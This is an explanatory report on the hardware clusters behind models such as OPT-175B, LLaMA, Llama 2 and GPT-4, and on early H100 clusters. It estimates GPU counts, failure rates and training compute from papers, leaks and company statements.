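Meta trained OPT-175B just before it announced the SuperCluster, but on a different machine. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that training used 992 A100s, and Microsoft's *Meta selects Azure as strategic cloud provider to advance AI innovation* confirms that it took place on Azure. Microsoft also announced that Meta would use a dedicated Azure cluster of 5,400 A100s. Redmond Magazine's *Meta Taps Latest Azure Virtual Machines for AI Research* (2022) dates that deal to May 25, 2022, more than four months after training had ended, so the larger cluster should not be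 counted as the one used for OPT-175B.

Meta published the team's 114-page logbook along with the model. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) explains that Meta wanted to disclose how much human work a run needs when machines fail or training becomes unstable. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team had 1,024 GPUs for three months and used 992 for the main run, leaving four servers, presumably as spares. The team had already lost some early runs to a bug in the code that split the model between GPUs.

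Over about two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 servers in a job that used 124 at a time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the job also restarted automatically at least 70 times, which brings the average to about one restart every 13 or 14 hours. For a manual restart, engineers paused the job, tested the servers, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy. In its logbook, the team put the cost of idle servers at $2,500 an hour, or about $2.40 per GPU.

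Lockwood estimates in *OPT-175B* that the GPUs were training for only 52% to 59% of the run. The whole job required 4.3 × 10^23 operations, and each GPU reached 147 TFLOP/s, or 47% of its peak. At that speed, the work would take 33 or 34 days. The run lasted 63 days, from November 5, 2021, to January 6, 2022, although one of its leaders has put the training time at 56 days.

The true share may be somewhat higher, because Zhang and colleagues give 147 TFLOP/s as the most they achieved rather than the average. Some of the lost time had mathematical causes rather than faulty hardware. The model's errors sometimes shot up, and the team had to go back to an earlier copy and continue with a lower learning rate.

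OPT-175B had as many parameters and training tokens as GPT-3, so training it took the same 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 21% of what 992 A100s could do in 56 days at peak performance, so assuming the usual 40% utilization would overestimate the training compute by a factor of almost two.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta trained its next major language model, LLaMA 65B, on 2,048 A100s. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, report that each GPU processed about 380 tokens per second, so the 1.4 trillion tokens took

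1.4 × 10^12 ÷ (380 × 2,048) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or 21 days

For a model with 65.2 billion parameters, this speed means a utilisation of 48%. The 21 days are calculated from the speed and exclude interruptions. When Touvron and colleagues compared the model's energy use with that of OPT-175B, they similarly assumed that OPT-175B took 34 days on 992 GPUs. That is close to the pure computing time and far less than the two months the run occupied the machines.

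The LLaMA paper, published in February 2023, describes the GPUs but names no cluster. In the May announcement, Meta stated that it had used the Research SuperCluster, which makes this a case of confirmed use. The job would have filled

2,048 ÷ 16,000 = 12.8%

of the finished cluster, or 34% of the 6,080 GPUs in the first phase. Meta did not say how many GPUs were installed when the run took place, so the actual share was probably somewhere between the two.

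The final training runs for all four LLaMA models took 1.77 million GPU-hours, equal to 36 days on 2,048 GPUs. But Touvron and colleagues estimate that they used that many GPUs for about five months, so roughly three quarters of the time presumably went to experiments, tests and failed attempts.

Meta trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, on the SuperCluster and at least one of the production clusters that otherwise serve its products. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) lists the GPU-hours for each model but not the number of GPUs or which cluster trained it. Meta capped each GPU at 400 watts on the SuperCluster and 350 watts on the production cluster. The paper lists 350 watts for the 34-billion-parameter model and 400 for the other three, so Meta almost certainly trained the largest, with 70 billion parameters, on the SuperCluster.

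The largest model's 1,720,320 GPU-hours also suggest how many GPUs it used. They equal exactly 35 days on 2,048 GPUs or 70 days on 1,024. The shorter run is more plausible, since Meta had already used 2,048 GPUs for LLaMA.

| Model | A100s | Cluster | GPU-hours | Days of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | Azure | 809,472 | 34 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2,048 | Research SuperCluster | 1,022,362 | 21 |
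| Llama 2 34B | unknown | production cluster, judging by its power limit | 1,038,336 | 21 if on 2,048 GPUs |
| Llama 2 70B | probably 2,048 | Research SuperCluster, judging by its power limit | 1,720,320 | 35 if on 2,048 GPUs |

Using two clusters let Meta compare their networks. Both had 200-gigabit links, but the production cluster used Ethernet, which is cheaper than InfiniBand. Touvron and colleagues found that Ethernet scaled almost as well up to 2,000 GPUs.

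### Why no job filled the SuperCluster

In theory, all 16,000 GPUs could have trained Llama 2 70B in four and a half days. Meta never ran such a job, partly because many teams shared the machine. Kokolis and colleagues analyzed 11 months of records from the two sister clusters, covering 4 million jobs. The SuperCluster started about 7,200 jobs a day and kept 83% of its capacity in use. More than 40% of jobs used a single GPU. The largest jobs used about 4,000 GPUs, a quarter of the machine, and took 12% of the computing time.

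Failures were the other reason. The SuperCluster averaged 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, about half the rate implied by the restarts of OPT-175B. A job stops when any of its servers fails, so the average time between failures is

1 ÷ (number of servers × failures per server per day)

For 2,048 GPUs, or 256 servers, this gives 0.6 days, or about 14 hours. For 16,384 GPUs it gives 1.8 hours, which is also the projection by Kokolis and colleagues. (Their text puts the observed average for 1,024 GPUs at 7.9 hours, but the formula gives 29 hours for that size and 7.2 hours for 4,096. As they also write that jobs of about 4,000 GPUs failed roughly every 10 hours, the 7.9 hours probably belong to that size.)

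Each failure costs the time to restart plus, on average, half the interval between saved copies. Large jobs typically saved a copy every hour. If a restart takes five minutes, each failure wastes 35 minutes, and the share of time left for useful training is roughly

1 − (failures per day × 35 ÷ 1,440)

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The formula leaves out the time spent saving copies and waiting for free GPUs.

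| GPUs in the job | Hours between failures | Time left for useful training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 29 | 98% |
| 2,048 | 14 | 96% |
| 4,096 | 7.2 | 92% |
| 12,000 | 2.5 | 76% |
| 16,000 | 1.8 | 68% |

Failures were a minor problem for a job of LLaMA's size, but a job on the whole machine would have lost almost a third of its time to them. Saving progress every ten minutes would have cut the loss to 9%, if each save was quick. These figures are averages from 2023 and 2024, when the rate varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A faulty driver caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links caused a spike in the summer of 2024.

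Large jobs also disrupted smaller ones. When a high-priority job restarted, the scheduling software could stop lower-priority jobs to make room for it. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, which interrupted other jobs 548 times.

### Other A100 clusters

The SuperCluster was probably the largest A100 cluster whose owner published its exact size, although the one Microsoft built for OpenAI to train GPT-4 was probably larger. The table uses commonly quoted chip counts, some of them rounded, for the other main machines of the period. Each peak is the number of chips times the chip's usual rating.

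| Machine | Owner | Accelerators | 16-bit peak (EFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | Nvidia | 4,480 A100s | 1.4 |
| Tesla's cluster, 2021 | Tesla | 5,760 A100s | 1.8 |
| Perlmutter | NERSC, United States | about 6,160 A100s | 1.9 |
| Leonardo | Cineca, Italy | about 13,800 A100s | at least 4.3 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, United States | about 37,600 AMD MI250Xs | 14.4 |
| OceanLight | National center in Qingdao, China | over 100,000 Sunway processors | about 6 |
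| Cloud Brain II | Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910s | about 1 |

Selene succeeded Nvidia's V100 SuperPOD. Nvidia and Microsoft used it to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters. Google's comparison of this model with PaLM lists 2,240 A100s, exactly half of Selene's total. Tesla presented its cluster in June 2021 and used it to develop driver-assistance software, which learns from video recorded by the company's cars. The cluster had grown to 7,360 A100s by August 2022. Tesla has not said how many of these GPUs it used for any one network.

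Perlmutter and Leonardo, like Summit, are public machines that scientists share. Researchers used Perlmutter in developing FourCastNet, a neural network for weather forecasting, and later used Leonardo to train Minerva, a family of Italian language models. Neither project needed anything close to the full machine. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, the best-known language model from a public machine of this period, on a smaller system, the French supercomputer Jean Zay. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 384 A100s. Touvron and colleagues list its training at 1,082,880 GPU-hours, or about 118 days on 384 GPUs. LLaMA 65B took slightly fewer GPU-hours, on more than five times as many chips.

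### Frontier and the Chinese machines

Frontier took first place in the Top500 in mid-2022. Each of its AMD accelerators has a 16-bit peak of 383 TFLOP/s, a little more than an A100. Their combined peak is 14.4 EFLOP/s, equal to about 46,000 A100s, while 25,000 A100s have a peak of 7.8 EFLOP/s. Among the machines whose chips were disclosed, Frontier was the largest of 2022 in 16-bit arithmetic, ahead of Google's Oklahoma hub. Some sources give its chip count as about 75,000 because each accelerator contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs.

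Oak Ridge built Frontier for science, and no company is known to have trained a leading model on it. Oak Ridge researchers tested how fast part of the machine could train a trillion-parameter language model, but did not finish training it.

OceanLight had far more processors than Frontier, but it is doubtful whether they count as AI chips. Pilz and colleagues count a chip outside their hardware dataset only if it supports 16-bit or similar arithmetic, has dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, has fast memory and has been used to train a notable model. The Sunway processor handles 16-bit numbers at about 55 TFLOP/s, less than half the speed of a V100. It probably doesn't qualify, because it uses general-purpose vector units for this arithmetic and its memory is comparatively slow.

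Chinese researchers used 96,000 of OceanLight's processors for a training experiment called BaGuaLu. They ran a language model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 1 EFLOP/s, with only a small part of the model active for each token. The experiment used a record number of processors for one network, but it was only a speed test, like Google's job on 50,944 TPUs.

Cloud Brain II in Shenzhen was much smaller but was used to train well-known models. Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory used 2,048 of its chips, half the machine, to train PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters that they presented in April 2021. Later that year Baidu, the Chinese search company, used some of Cloud Brain II's chips and its own V100s to train the 260-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

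## 2022: the cluster that trained GPT-4

OpenAI trained GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, on a machine Microsoft had built for it in Iowa. Training ended in August 2022. Neither company has disclosed how many chips the machine had. The usual figure, about 25,000 A100s, comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. If it is right, the machine had a peak of 7.8 EFLOP/s, about 50% more than Meta's finished Research SuperCluster and a little less than Google's hub in Oklahoma.

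### What OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed

OpenAI named the type of GPU used to train GPT-3 and published the training compute, but it published neither for GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. Some of the report's charts compare GPT-4 with models trained on a thousandth of its compute or less, but OpenAI labeled the axis in fractions of GPT-4's compute instead of FLOP, so they don't reveal the total.

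The list of contributors gives a little more detail. OpenAI credits a "supercomputing lead", 10 people for scaling the compute cluster and 24 for "training run babysitting", and it thanks Microsoft's Azure cloud for designing and managing the infrastructure. In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI wrote that it had spent two years rebuilding its software and designing a supercomputer with Azure. A year earlier, it had trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as a "test run" of the system.

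Nidhi Chappell, who ran Azure's supercomputing business, told The Next Platform in March 2023 that she could not share how many GPUs Microsoft had connected for OpenAI, only that it was "a magnitude bigger than 256". When the interviewer guessed that Microsoft's largest system had 80,000 to 100,000 GPUs, she would not comment except to call it "a pretty big number". She said that any Azure customer could rent 4,000 GPUs on one InfiniBand network, and that Microsoft extended the same design for bigger customers.

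The closest figure to an official count comes from DatacenterDynamics, which reported that month that Microsoft had deployed "tens of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs together on one type of network. Taken literally, that means at least 20,000. But the passage describes Microsoft's work for OpenAI in general, so the total could include the 10,000 V100s in the earlier machine.

At the Build conference in May 2024, Microsoft's Kevin Scott compared the company's three successive machines for OpenAI to sea animals. The one that trained GPT-3 was a shark, the one that Microsoft delivered in 2022 and that trained GPT-4 was an orca, and the newest was a whale. Scott did not say whether he was comparing the animals by length or weight, or the machines by chips or speed. An orca is perhaps one and a half times as long as a great white shark and several times as heavy. A machine with 25,000 A100s would have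 two and a half times as many chips as the V100 machine that trained GPT-3 and six times its peak performance, and either ratio could fit his comparison.

Scott's remarks establish that GPT-4 had a new and larger machine, which arrived in 2022. Its chips were almost certainly A100s. Microsoft did not introduce its H100 servers until the week OpenAI released GPT-4, seven months after training had ended. The V100 machine was far too slow, since at the 20% utilisation OpenAI achieved on GPT-3, it would have needed almost three years to do the computing that outsiders attribute to GPT-4.

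### The site in Iowa

Microsoft kept the location secret until late May 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, said in a speech that GPT-4 "was literally made next to cornfields west of Des Moines". O'Brien and Fingerhut (2023) reported the remark that September in an Associated Press article, *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft’s water consumption*. According to Smith, Microsoft built the data center exclusively for OpenAI to train the model. GPT-4 counts as a confirmed use of Microsoft's Iowa cluster because the owner said so directly.

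Microsoft's own account, *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI*, published the same month, describes a supercomputer in West Des Moines that the company built for OpenAI and considers among the largest in the world. It doesn't give the number of GPUs or the delivery date.

It is unclear whether Iowa had one such machine or two. Microsoft credits "those systems", plural, with helping to develop GPT-4. According to the same article, after the two companies became partners in 2019, they began designing a custom system for Iowa because it already had suitable buildings. Katie Mayer, who manages the partnership at OpenAI, described Iowa as the place where their supercomputing work began. These statements would be consistent with the V100 machine having been in Iowa too, but Microsoft had refused to tell the Associated Press where that machine was. If both were there, "the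 Iowa supercomputer" could refer to either, and a count of OpenAI's GPUs in Iowa could combine the two.

Microsoft has not identified the campus either. It had three campuses in West Des Moines by 2023 and planned to open two more by the end of that year. O'Brien and Fingerhut found that Microsoft's data centers in the area used 11.5 million gallons of water, about 6% of the district's total use, in July 2022, the month before the training ended. Public water records don't narrow down the location because this figure covers every Microsoft data center there. The figure also depends on the weather, since Microsoft cools the buildings with outside air and draws water only when the temperature exceeds 29.3 °C.

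### Where the figure of 25,000 comes from

SemiAnalysis published its account on July 10, 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources". The details were for paying subscribers, but they soon leaked on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Copies such as *GPT-4 Tokens* give these figures for the training run:

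- about 25,000 A100s, running for 90 to 100 days
- utilisation of 32% to 36%
- training compute of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, or 68 times that of GPT-3
- a cost of about $63 million, at roughly $1 per GPU-hour

The middle of each range gives

25,000 × 312 TFLOP/s × 34% × 95 days ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which matches the stated total. The low ends give 1.9 × 10^25 and the high ends 2.4 × 10^25. The cost is slightly off, because 63 million GPU-hours would be 105 days on 25,000 GPUs, but a price of $1.10 an hour would explain that.

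The leaked description of the model allows a second calculation. GPT-4 is supposedly a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The Decoder lists 16 "experts" of 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token, and training data of 13 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the experts account for

6 × 2 × 1.11 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

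The missing fifth would have to come from about 54 billion parameters that every token uses. Adding those to the 16 experts gives 1.83 trillion parameters, close to the leaked total of 1.8 trillion. The numbers are consistent, but they would also be consistent if someone had guessed a few of them and calculated the rest.

According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI split each layer across a group of eight GPUs, much as in Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and spread the model's 120 layers over 15 such groups in sequence, with eight layers in each. One copy of the model therefore took up 120 GPUs, and 25,000 GPUs had room for 208 copies.

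Memory would have been tight. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a later SemiAnalysis article, puts the parameters and the optimizer's data (running values kept for each parameter during training) at up to 10.8 terabytes. Split over 120 GPUs, that is 90 gigabytes each, more than any A100 can hold. A plausible explanation, given in the leak, is that OpenAI probably used ZeRO, a technique that spreads the optimizer's data over all the copies of the model instead of storing it in full with each one. The parameters alone, at two bytes each, take up 30 gigabytes per GPU.

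#### Was the run stable?

According to the leaked text, utilisation was extremely low, partly because an "absurd number of failures" forced OpenAI to go back to saved copies. At the failure rate of Meta's SuperCluster, a job on 3,125 servers would fail 20 times a day, or once every 71 minutes. With hourly saves and five-minute restarts, OpenAI would have lost about half its time. An average utilisation of 34% is therefore believable. It isn't unusually low either, since PaLM averaged 31% to 35% over its whole run.

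OpenAI, however, called the run "unprecedentedly stable", at least by its own standards. It went on to write about predicting the model's performance in advance, so it may have meant that the model's errors fell smoothly, without the sudden jumps seen in OPT-175B's training. That can happen even when servers break down every hour, so the two descriptions need not conflict.

### SemiAnalysis's three versions

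SemiAnalysis has returned to the subject twice, and its accounts do not agree:

| Published | A100s | Model trained on them | Length of run | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | about 25,000 | GPT-4 | 90 to 100 days | 32% to 36% |
| June 2024 | about 20,000 | GPT-4 | 90 to 100 days | about 42% (implied) |
| November 2025 | about 25,000 | GPT-3.5 | not given | not given |

In the 2024 version, Patel and Nishball kept the training compute and the length of the run the same but reduced the number of GPUs by a fifth. They gave the cluster's peak as 6.28 EFLOP/s, which corresponds to 20,100 A100s. With fewer GPUs, the same total implies a utilisation of 42% instead of 34%. The cluster may have had 25,000 GPUs, with the job using 20,000 at a time and the rest kept as spares or doing other work, but this is a guess, and 5,000 would be a lot of spares.

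Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, describe OpenAI's first major training cluster, in Iowa, as the place "where GPT 3.5 was trained". They believe it has about 25,000 A100s in two halls of a single building and uses about 19 MW. SemiAnalysis has therefore linked about 25,000 A100s to GPT-3.5 in this article and to GPT-4 in another.

Read strictly, the later article identifies no cluster that could have trained GPT-4. The second major cluster that Ontiveros and colleagues describe is in Arizona, where Microsoft completed the first building in 2023 and filled it with H100s. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by then, and Smith had said plainly that it was trained in Iowa.

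The most likely explanation is that one machine trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is also the natural reading of OpenAI's remark about a test run. The dates fit, since OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 around March 2022, and a GPT-4 run of 90 to 100 days that ended in August would have begun around May. But OpenAI mentioned its new software and its new supercomputer together, and by "the system" it could have meant mainly the software. In that case, GPT-3.5 might have run on other hardware, and SemiAnalysis might have named the wrong model. Microsoft's account of where GPT-4 was trained should carry more weight than SemiAnalysis's.

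The 19 MW figure adds little evidence for the number of chips. By Pilz and colleagues' method, 25,000 A100s and their servers would need about 20 MW before cooling. The two figures are therefore consistent, but SemiAnalysis may have calculated one from the other.

### How long fewer GPUs would have taken

A figure of 10,000 A100s also circulates online, perhaps because people confuse this machine with the earlier one, which had 10,000 V100s. If the training compute was 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, the choices are:

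| A100s | Peak (EFLOP/s) | Days at 34% utilisation | Utilisation needed to finish in 95 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 235 | 84% |
| 15,000 | 4.7 | 156 | 56% |
| 20,000 | 6.2 | 117 | 42% |
| 25,000 | 7.8 | 94 | 34% |
| 30,000 | 9.4 | 78 | 28% |

Training GPT-4 on 10,000 GPUs in 95 days would have required 84% utilization. No documented run of this kind has come near that, and PaLM's record was 58%, so 10,000 GPUs could not have done the job in that time. They could have done it in eight months, however, and the only source for the 95-day figure is the same leak that gives the figure of 25,000 GPUs.

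OpenAI's dates give a looser minimum for the cluster's size. If training GPT-3.5 occupied the cluster until mid-March 2022, at most 170 days remained to finish GPT-4 by the end of August. In that time, 10,000 A100s would have had to average 47% of their peak throughput, including interruptions. Meta's OPT-175B run averaged about 21% by the same measure. At 34%, the minimum is about 14,000 GPUs. A cluster of 10,000 is therefore unlikely, but the dates are consistent with both 15,000 and 25,000. The minimum doesn't apply if GPT-3.5 was trained elsewhere or used only part of the cluster.

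### Many citations of one leak

Many others have repeated the estimate, which makes it look better supported than it is. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly SemiAnalysis's total, but says it calculated this figure from the training hardware and the length of the run. OpenAI has published neither, and the numbers in circulation are the leaked ones, so multiplying them again gives the same answer. Epoch AI marks its estimate as low-precision.

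*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), also published by Epoch AI, repeats the figure of 90 to 100 days and uses it to calculate that Microsoft's data center in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. This is a sensible use of a rough number, but it doesn't provide a second measurement of how long GPT-4's training took.

Even the rumors that preceded SemiAnalysis's article may not be independent evidence. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same and supposed that people were passing such information around. The Decoder treated the SemiAnalysis article as confirming most of what Hotz had shared, but both accounts could equally have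 come from the same source, with the number of experts changed in the retelling.

Another apparent confirmation comes from the AI company Inflection, which reported that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. If Inflection-2.5 took at least 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI assumes, then GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25. But Inflection had no official figure for GPT-4's compute, so it may have relied on the leak as well.

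Models whose developers published their size and training data provide better evidence. Patel and Nishball consider two such models from 2024, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to be roughly at GPT-4's level. Epoch AI estimates that training them took 1.8 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively. Training had become more efficient by 2024, so GPT-4 may have needed more computing than a later model of equal ability. The comparison still makes a total of a few times 10^25 FLOP plausible without relying on anything SemiAnalysis learned about OpenAI, but it doesn't show how many GPUs were used.

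OpenAI's budget provides another rough check. *Report on Frontier Model Training* cites leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022. At $1 per GPU-hour, 25,000 A100s would have cost $219 million for the entire year, so OpenAI could have afforded the cluster that SemiAnalysis describes, and perhaps a larger one.

### The racks on eBay

In October 2026 a dealer called Core 4 Solutions listed 300 racks of used AI servers on eBay at an asking price of $59.7 million. The racks held 9,600 A100s and 4,200 AMD processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The asking price was about $6,200 per GPU, servers included.

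The listing describes four servers in each rack and eight GPUs in each server, which makes

300 × 4 × 8 = 9,600 GPUs

Another count of the dealer's eBay stock is exactly twice as high, at 2,400 servers and 19,200 GPUs. The dealer may have had two lots of the same size, but the published description covers only one. The title of a piece about the hardware by the dealer's parent company refers to 21,000 GPUs from a "hyperscaler", one of the few companies that run very large clouds.

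According to the parts list, each server contains a Longs Peak card, a programmable network card that Microsoft uses in Azure, so the servers' previous owner was almost certainly Microsoft. The InfiniBand links in each server also match Azure's standard A100 design.

The racks may have come from the Iowa machine, since the dealer's warehouse is in neighboring Minnesota and few clusters had this many A100s. But Microsoft had A100s in many places, including a dedicated cluster of 5,400 for Meta. Chappell had told The Next Platform that Microsoft used the same building blocks for OpenAI as for every other Azure customer, so the racks' origin can't be determined from their hardware.

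The high ratio of processor cores to GPUs does point toward OpenAI. If the processors have 64 cores each, as Tom's Hardware reports, the lot has 28 cores per GPU, close to the 28.5 in OpenAI's V100 machine. Two processors in each GPU server would account for only 2,400 of the 4,200, so the rest must come from other servers. Microsoft may have built the A100 machine to the same proportions as its predecessor, or the dealer may have added unrelated servers to the lot.

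If all 19,200 or 21,000 GPUs were once in one cluster, its size would be closer to SemiAnalysis's 2024 figure of about 20,000 than to its figure of 25,000. But a seller's stock doesn't reliably indicate the size of a cluster, because Microsoft could have kept some of the GPUs or sold them elsewhere, and the dealer could have combined equipment from several sites. Shipping records from West Des Moines would show where the racks had stood, but not how many of them OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

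## 2023: the first H100 clusters

Nvidia's H100 reached customers in large numbers in 2023. Its peak 16-bit throughput is a little over three times that of the A100, so matching the 25,000 A100s that SemiAnalysis attributes to GPT-4's cluster would take about 8,000 H100s. Several companies soon claimed clusters two or three times that size, but few tested them publicly. The largest H100 cluster publicly tested that year was Microsoft's Eagle, with 14,400 GPUs. In March 2024 Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, but it is unclear whether either was running by the end of 2023.

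Most owners of AI clusters run neither Linpack nor the AI benchmark MLPerf, according to *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). The reported size of a typical cluster therefore comes only from its owner, and may describe a working machine, a plan or the most that a customer could order.

### Eagle

Eagle entered the Top500 in third place in November 2023, with a Linpack speed of 561 PFLOP/s (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2023). Frontier still led the list. Aurora, a new machine at Argonne National Laboratory, was second, reaching 585 PFLOP/s with half of its hardware.

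The Top500 entry doesn't give Eagle's number of GPUs. The figure of 14,400 comes from Azure's technology chief, Russinovich, in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*. But the details that TOP500 lists are enough to check it. They include a total of 2,073,600 "cores", which counts each of the 132 processing blocks in an H100 as one core. A server with eight H100s and two 48-core processors then has

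8 × 132 + 2 × 48 = 1,152 cores

and 2,073,600 ÷ 1,152 is exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 GPUs.

The entry also shows how long the test lasted. Eagle solved a system of 11.8 million equations. The table of coefficients takes up 1.1 million gigabytes in 64-bit numbers, or 77 gigabytes per GPU, which nearly fills an H100's memory of 80. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ operations, so the job required

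⅔ × (1.18 × 10^7)³ ≈ 1.09 × 10^21 operations

At 561 PFLOP/s, that takes 32 minutes. All 14,400 GPUs therefore worked together on one problem, but for far less time than the weeks or months a training run takes.

Eagle's 16-bit peak was

14,400 × 989 TFLOP/s = 1.42 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 14.2 EFLOP/s

Eagle's peak is 1.8 times that of the 25,000 A100s reported by SemiAnalysis and well above the 10.0 EFLOP/s of Google's speed test on TPU v5e chips that same month. Frontier's peak of 14.4 EFLOP/s was nearly equal to Eagle's. The half of Aurora that Argonne tested had a higher 16-bit peak than either, going by Intel's rating for the chips, but Argonne had not yet opened Aurora for regular use. Frontier and Aurora are government machines for science, so Eagle was the largest company-owned cluster to pass a public test.

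### GPT-3 in four minutes

Two other large H100 systems appeared in the MLPerf results that November. Nvidia and Microsoft had each used 10,752 H100s, with a combined 16-bit peak of 10.6 EFLOP/s per system, to train a model of GPT-3's size. Nvidia's run took 3.92 minutes, and Microsoft's, which the two companies submitted jointly, took 4.01. Nvidia describes them as two entirely different systems. Microsoft's *Azure sets a scale record in large language model training* says Microsoft's run used 1,344 virtual machines, the form in which Azure rents out its servers. Nvidia ran its software directly on the hardware, which accounts for at least some of the 2% difference in time.

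Microsoft wrote that its GPUs trained GPT-3 "to completion" in four minutes, but the benchmark covers only a small part of the training. The run starts from a saved copy of a partly trained model and ends when the model reaches a set accuracy. Nvidia calculated that at the speed of its record, the cluster could process 3.7 trillion tokens in eight days. In 3.92 minutes it therefore processed about

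3.7 × 10^12 × 3.92 ÷ (8 × 1,440) ≈ 1.3 billion tokens

or less than half a percent of the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

The eight-day run would have taken 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, one and a half times as much as training PaLM. But Nvidia's projection assumes that nothing breaks. At the failure rate Meta later experienced with H100s, a job on 10,752 H100s would stop about five times a day.

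The speeds are also hard to compare with those of ordinary training runs. In smaller tests with 512 and 768 GPUs, Nvidia reached 797 TFLOP/s per H100, or 81% of the chip's 16-bit peak, far more than any large run has achieved. This is probably because Nvidia's software did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit, where the peak is twice as high.

Microsoft's 10,752 GPUs may have been among those that ran Linpack as Eagle. The two tests appeared in the same month and used the same type of server and network. Microsoft does not say whether they overlapped, so adding the two numbers could count some GPUs twice.

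### Clusters that companies announced or offered

Four other H100 figures from 2023 still circulate. None comes with public confirmation that the full number of chips ever worked together at one site:

| Company | H100s commonly quoted | 16-bit peak if complete (EFLOP/s) | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22,000 | 21.8 | cluster under construction |
| Tesla | 10,000 | 9.9 | cluster starting up in August 2023 |
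| Google (A3) | up to 26,000 | 25.7 | cloud service |
| Amazon (P5) | up to 20,000 | 19.8 | cloud service |

Inflection's cluster is the only one of the four with public test results. CoreWeave, which built the cluster for Inflection, and Nvidia ran the GPT-3 benchmark on it in under 11 minutes, according to CoreWeave's *MLPerf Results*. The results came out in June 2023. The run used 3,584 H100s, the most in any MLPerf entry until the two runs in November. That is 16% of the planned 22,000, so the run confirms that the cluster existed by mid-2023 but not that it reached full size.

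Tesla's figure of 10,000 H100s is plausible, since the company already had more than 7,000 A100s a year earlier. But without a test or a published training run, it is hard to tell whether the cluster was in full use or Tesla had only begun to switch it on.

#### Why "up to" is a ceiling

The Google and Amazon figures are the most that a customer could order in principle. Microsoft introduced its H100 servers in March 2023 in sizes from eight GPUs to thousands, according to its *Azure previews powerful and scalable virtual machine to help customers accelerate AI*. A provider can advertise the top of such a range before building anything that large.

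The top of the range often depends on the network. The InfiniBand switches that Nvidia sold with the H100 have 64 ports. In a two-layer network with no bottlenecks, each lower switch uses 32 ports for GPUs and 32 for links to the upper layer. Each upper switch has room for links to 64 lower ones, so the network can connect

64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs

A third layer of switches raises the limit to 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 GPUs. A cloud company that plans for three layers can truthfully offer "up to" tens of thousands of GPUs while it has only a few thousand installed. Even when the network is full, the company usually divides the GPUs among many customers, so a single job might never use them all.

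The clusters Microsoft builds for OpenAI differ from those it builds for other customers mainly in the size of their networks. Bisson quotes Russinovich as saying that one InfiniBand network covers OpenAI's whole supercomputer, while other customers get networks of 1,000 to 2,000 servers with 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs. The two ranges don't match, because 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each have only 16,000 GPUs. Russinovich may have meant 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs, which is about as many as two layers of switches can connect.

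Amazon's offer raises the additional problem of location, since the company did not say whether each cluster was on one campus.

### The machine that Eagle was part of

Microsoft had more H100s than the 14,400 it used for the Top500 test. In *What runs GPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot?* (Microsoft Mechanics, 2024), an interview in the company's own video series, Russinovich said that those GPUs were at the time "just a fraction of the ultimate scale" of the supercomputer Microsoft built in November 2023 to train OpenAI's next large models.

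"Ultimate scale" is the size Microsoft was building toward. The remark shows that Eagle was part of something larger, but not how much of the rest was running by December 2023. The same week, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the machine in the test used a very small fraction of a different total, Microsoft's cloud infrastructure, which is spread over more than 60 regions of the world (Nadella, 2024, *Microsoft Build 2024*).

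Nadella added that Microsoft had since expanded its capacity by 30 times Eagle's computing power. Russinovich put the rate at five Eagles a month, which over six months makes the same 30. In GPUs, this is

5 × 14,400 = 72,000 H100s a month, or 432,000 in six months

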